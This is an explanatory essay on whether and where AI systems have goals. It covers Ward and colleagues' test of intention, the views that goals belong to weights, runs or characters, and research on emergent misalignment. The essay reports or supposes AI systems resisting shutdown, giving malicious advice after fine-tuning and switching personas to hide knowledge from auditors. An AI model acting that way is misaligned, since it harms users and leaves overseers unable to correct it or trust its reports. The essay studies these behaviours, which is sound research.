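A system's actions have many effects, and only some of them are goals. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knew this would happen, but it wasn't why he lit the fire. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good for the agent. Leaving out some refinements, the condition is

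$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility from what it actually does, π. The right side is its expected utility from an alternative, π̂, if the outcomes Y stay as they would have been under π.

Suppose the insurance payment is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 2, so the fire gains him 8 and doing nothing gains him 0. If he were going to get the payment anyway, doing nothing would gain him 10, which is more than 8, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, doing nothing would still gain him 0, so destroying the car was a side effect. The definition also requires Y to contain nothing unnecessary, since otherwise the car could count as intended just because it was listed with the payment. But Y may need several members. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress her friends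 and save tax, when none of these reasons alone would have been enough.

On this definition, a system intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to work the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. We can extend the test to separate means from ends. If the coffee is certain to arrive anyway, the robot has no reason to get beans, but if the beans are certain to arrive, it still has a reason to make coffee. A robot that resists being switched off only so that it can deliver the coffee should stop once it has delivered the cup. If it goes on resisting, it has some other reason to stay on.

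Researchers seldom know what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. When they applied it to CoinRun, the original agent still headed for the end of the level even with the coin placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for it to run there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes.

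The test is less reliable with language models. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to. It refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the user named it, in which case it hadn't intended to teach him and the test gives the wrong answer. Or it may have understood from the start, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case it may have intended to teach him, as the test implies. Either way, the added sentence was meant only to establish that the user already knew how to make the explosive, but it also changed GPT-4's understanding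 or its priorities. This is a serious limit on testing goals in altered situations, because almost any alteration adds or changes text that a language model reads, which can affect its behavior in other ways.

### Candidates for the bearer

A chatbot's goal could belong to its weights, to a single run (one conversation or one attempt at a task), to the model together with its tools and instructions, or to the character it portrays.

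Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarizes Chalmers's reasons. The weights are numbers and compute nothing by themselves. A particular machine doesn't fit either, because it serves many conversations at once and one conversation can move between machines. A provider can even switch models halfway through without seeming to replace the user's conversation partner. This leaves a "thread", a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far from the previous one. Congdon objects that someone could alternate between two companies' models word by word and probably still get coherent replies, so it is unclear where one thread ends and another begins.

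Chalmers attributes only "quasi-desires" to these entities, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had desires. He admits that this standard is low enough for a robot vacuum cleaner with a map to meet.

A more practical approach is to change one part of the system at a time and see whether the goal remains. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped hinting if the user mentioned bananas. Without the instruction, it would have had no reason to do this, so the goal belonged to the model with its instructions and not to the weights alone. If a tendency persists across varied instructions and tools, it makes more sense to attribute it to the weights.

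A model's weights may explain a run's goal without having that goal themselves. If two people play chess against each other and both ask the same model for moves, one run is trying to win as White and the other as Black, but it would be odd to say the weights are trying to do both.

Companies raise a similar question, because a firm can be trying to enter the Portuguese market even if none of its employees cares about Portugal, and it can keep trying after everyone who started the project has left. Similarly, a model with tools and instructions might pursue something that none of its parts pursues. But a company's directors have the authority to set its aims, and minutes record what they decided, while nobody can give a network a learned goal just by deciding on one. Employees also have their own aims and can resign. Runs of the same model differ only in their inputs and in chance, so a group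 of them is more like a firm staffed by copies of one person.

### Actors and characters

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose that a chatbot plays a character. The developer places a description of a helpful assistant, often with some sample dialogue, before the user's first message. The model then continues the text with what such an assistant would plausibly say. On their view, the character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the underlying model has none, not even simulated ones.

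"Role play with large language models" compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a script, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. The paper's example is a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the user's questions and finally names, say, a teapot. If the user has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits all the same answers, because it never chose one at the start.

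We could test a character's goals the same way. If a model plays a schemer who finally explains what he was after, and he names money in half of the regenerated replies and revenge in the other half, then the earlier conversation hadn't fixed his goal. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model can commit to an object by writing it down where the user doesn't see it. Many current models reason in writing before they reply, so they can commit to a goal the same way.

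The comparison with acting fails in two ways. An actor who plays Hamlet has a life and aims outside the play, and nobody has shown that a language model has anything similar. Stabbing Polonius on stage also harms nobody, but if a model plays a saboteur while connected to a company's server, any files it deletes are really gone. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does so starts to look "a little moot" once a system can send emails.

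Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and argue that the characters may really have beliefs, desires and intentions. Jonathan Birch had objected that a lasting character is an illusion, since data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each process a different step of the conversation. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, not in the data centres. They say we can attribute mental states to it because doing so lets us predict how the conversation will go.

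Keeling and Street don't attribute a mind to every character whose desires help predict what happens. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a bard who longs to follow her. We can predict the game quite well from what the queen and the bard want, but more simply and reliably from what Roberta and Callum are doing, so there are two minds at the table, not four. Keeling and Street think a conversation with a chatbot is different, because no player behind the character explains it better. Their argument assumes interpretationism without trying to prove it, and also depends on there being no such player.

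### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 result from Betley and colleagues makes the question of which thing has the goal more pressing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

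Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects didn't become misaligned, so the cause was the bad advice rather than the extra training itself.

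The rate of misaligned answers varies widely with the model, the questions and the standard for calling an answer misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, with 1,344 answers from each. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports 6% to 12.6% for three other models, which had given no misaligned answers before. Most answers in both studies were not misaligned, which is hard to explain if a single malicious goal governs everything the model does.

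*The persona selection model*, an essay that Anthropic published in 2026, explains the effect through characters. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional figures. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% chance to the Assistant's being malicious, and that a malicious assistant would slip in flawed code half the time and a decent one 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the chance of malice is

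$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

After two, it is about 96%. The numbers are invented, but they show how examples about code could change answers about politics. A decent assistant would also write flawed code if the user asked for it, so an example with such a request is no longer evidence of malice. In experiments, adding these requests to the training examples prevented the broader misalignment.

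The networks' internal activations also provide evidence. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. According to Anthropic's essay, the same pattern is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four models with public weights. Strengthening single patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination.

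This is good evidence that the fine-tuning draws on characters the model already knew, but the models don't behave like one consistent villain. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) showed six fine-tuned models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which was more like them. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on flawed code or on bad security or legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they too gave many harmful answers. A villain might lie about itself, so choosing the aligned description doesn't rule one out.

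*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment is partly damage to the model. Models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers to questionnaires when playing various roles, as if they could no longer keep the roles apart.

### Whether the network or the character has the goal

If the fine-tuned network were only playing a villain, we might expect it to keep track of the truth while saying what the villain would say. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with probes that score statements on a scale where false ones average 0 and true ones average 1. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, falsehoods that the figure would have believed moved up the scale by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version, falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities moved up by 0.28. When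 challenged, the misaligned version also stood by the tested claims 56% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the versions trained as historical figures.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups of models faced different claims, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes might measure something like plausibility. It still suggests that emergent misalignment changes more than what the model says, but the evidence is about something like belief, and a change in belief doesn't by itself show that the model has a goal.

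Most of these experiments don't show that anything has a malicious goal. A model's statement that it would like to rule the world doesn't show that it has that goal, and a model that gives dangerous medical advice may just have a habit of giving bad answers. Ward and colleagues' approach suggests a better test, in which a user convinces the model that he will do the opposite of whatever it recommends. A model that aims to harm him should then give good advice, while one that only has a habit of giving bad advice will keep giving it.

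Suppose it passes this test for malice. Finding an internal state that represents harm and guides the output wouldn't tell us whether the network or the character has the goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model continues a story in which David gives a colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. To write this well, the model needs something that represents David's ambition and guides what David does next, but we wouldn't say that the model wants the job. In the story, the model's words only describe David's actions, but when a computer carries out a model's words as commands, portraying the pursuit of a goal has the same effects as pursuing it.

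The two answers still lead to different predictions. If the goal belongs to the character, it should disappear when the model plays someone else. If it belongs to the network, it should show up whatever part the model is playing, and perhaps when it is playing none. Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote the start of a user's message, saying that a coin toss would decide between a task the model usually prefers and one it usually avoids, and had the model complete it. In one version, the model wrote that the coin had landed on the preferred task's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across many versions, while the model before its later training typically gave each side about 50%.

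So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice, which counts against the view that the trained network is a neutral simulator and only the character has preferences. But Anthropic points out that the character's traits may affect everything the network writes. It also found that when Claude was given a request for a poem about cats outside the usual chat format, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, with no sign of an agent pursuing its own aims.

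A system could also have a goal that none of its characters has. Anthropic imagines a model trained to keep users engaged that learns to switch to whichever character is holding the user's attention, although no character is trying to keep the user engaged. In another example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to answer as Bob when asked about them and as Alice otherwise. An auditor who interviewed both characters would find that neither lies, and might never discover that the system was hiding what it knew.
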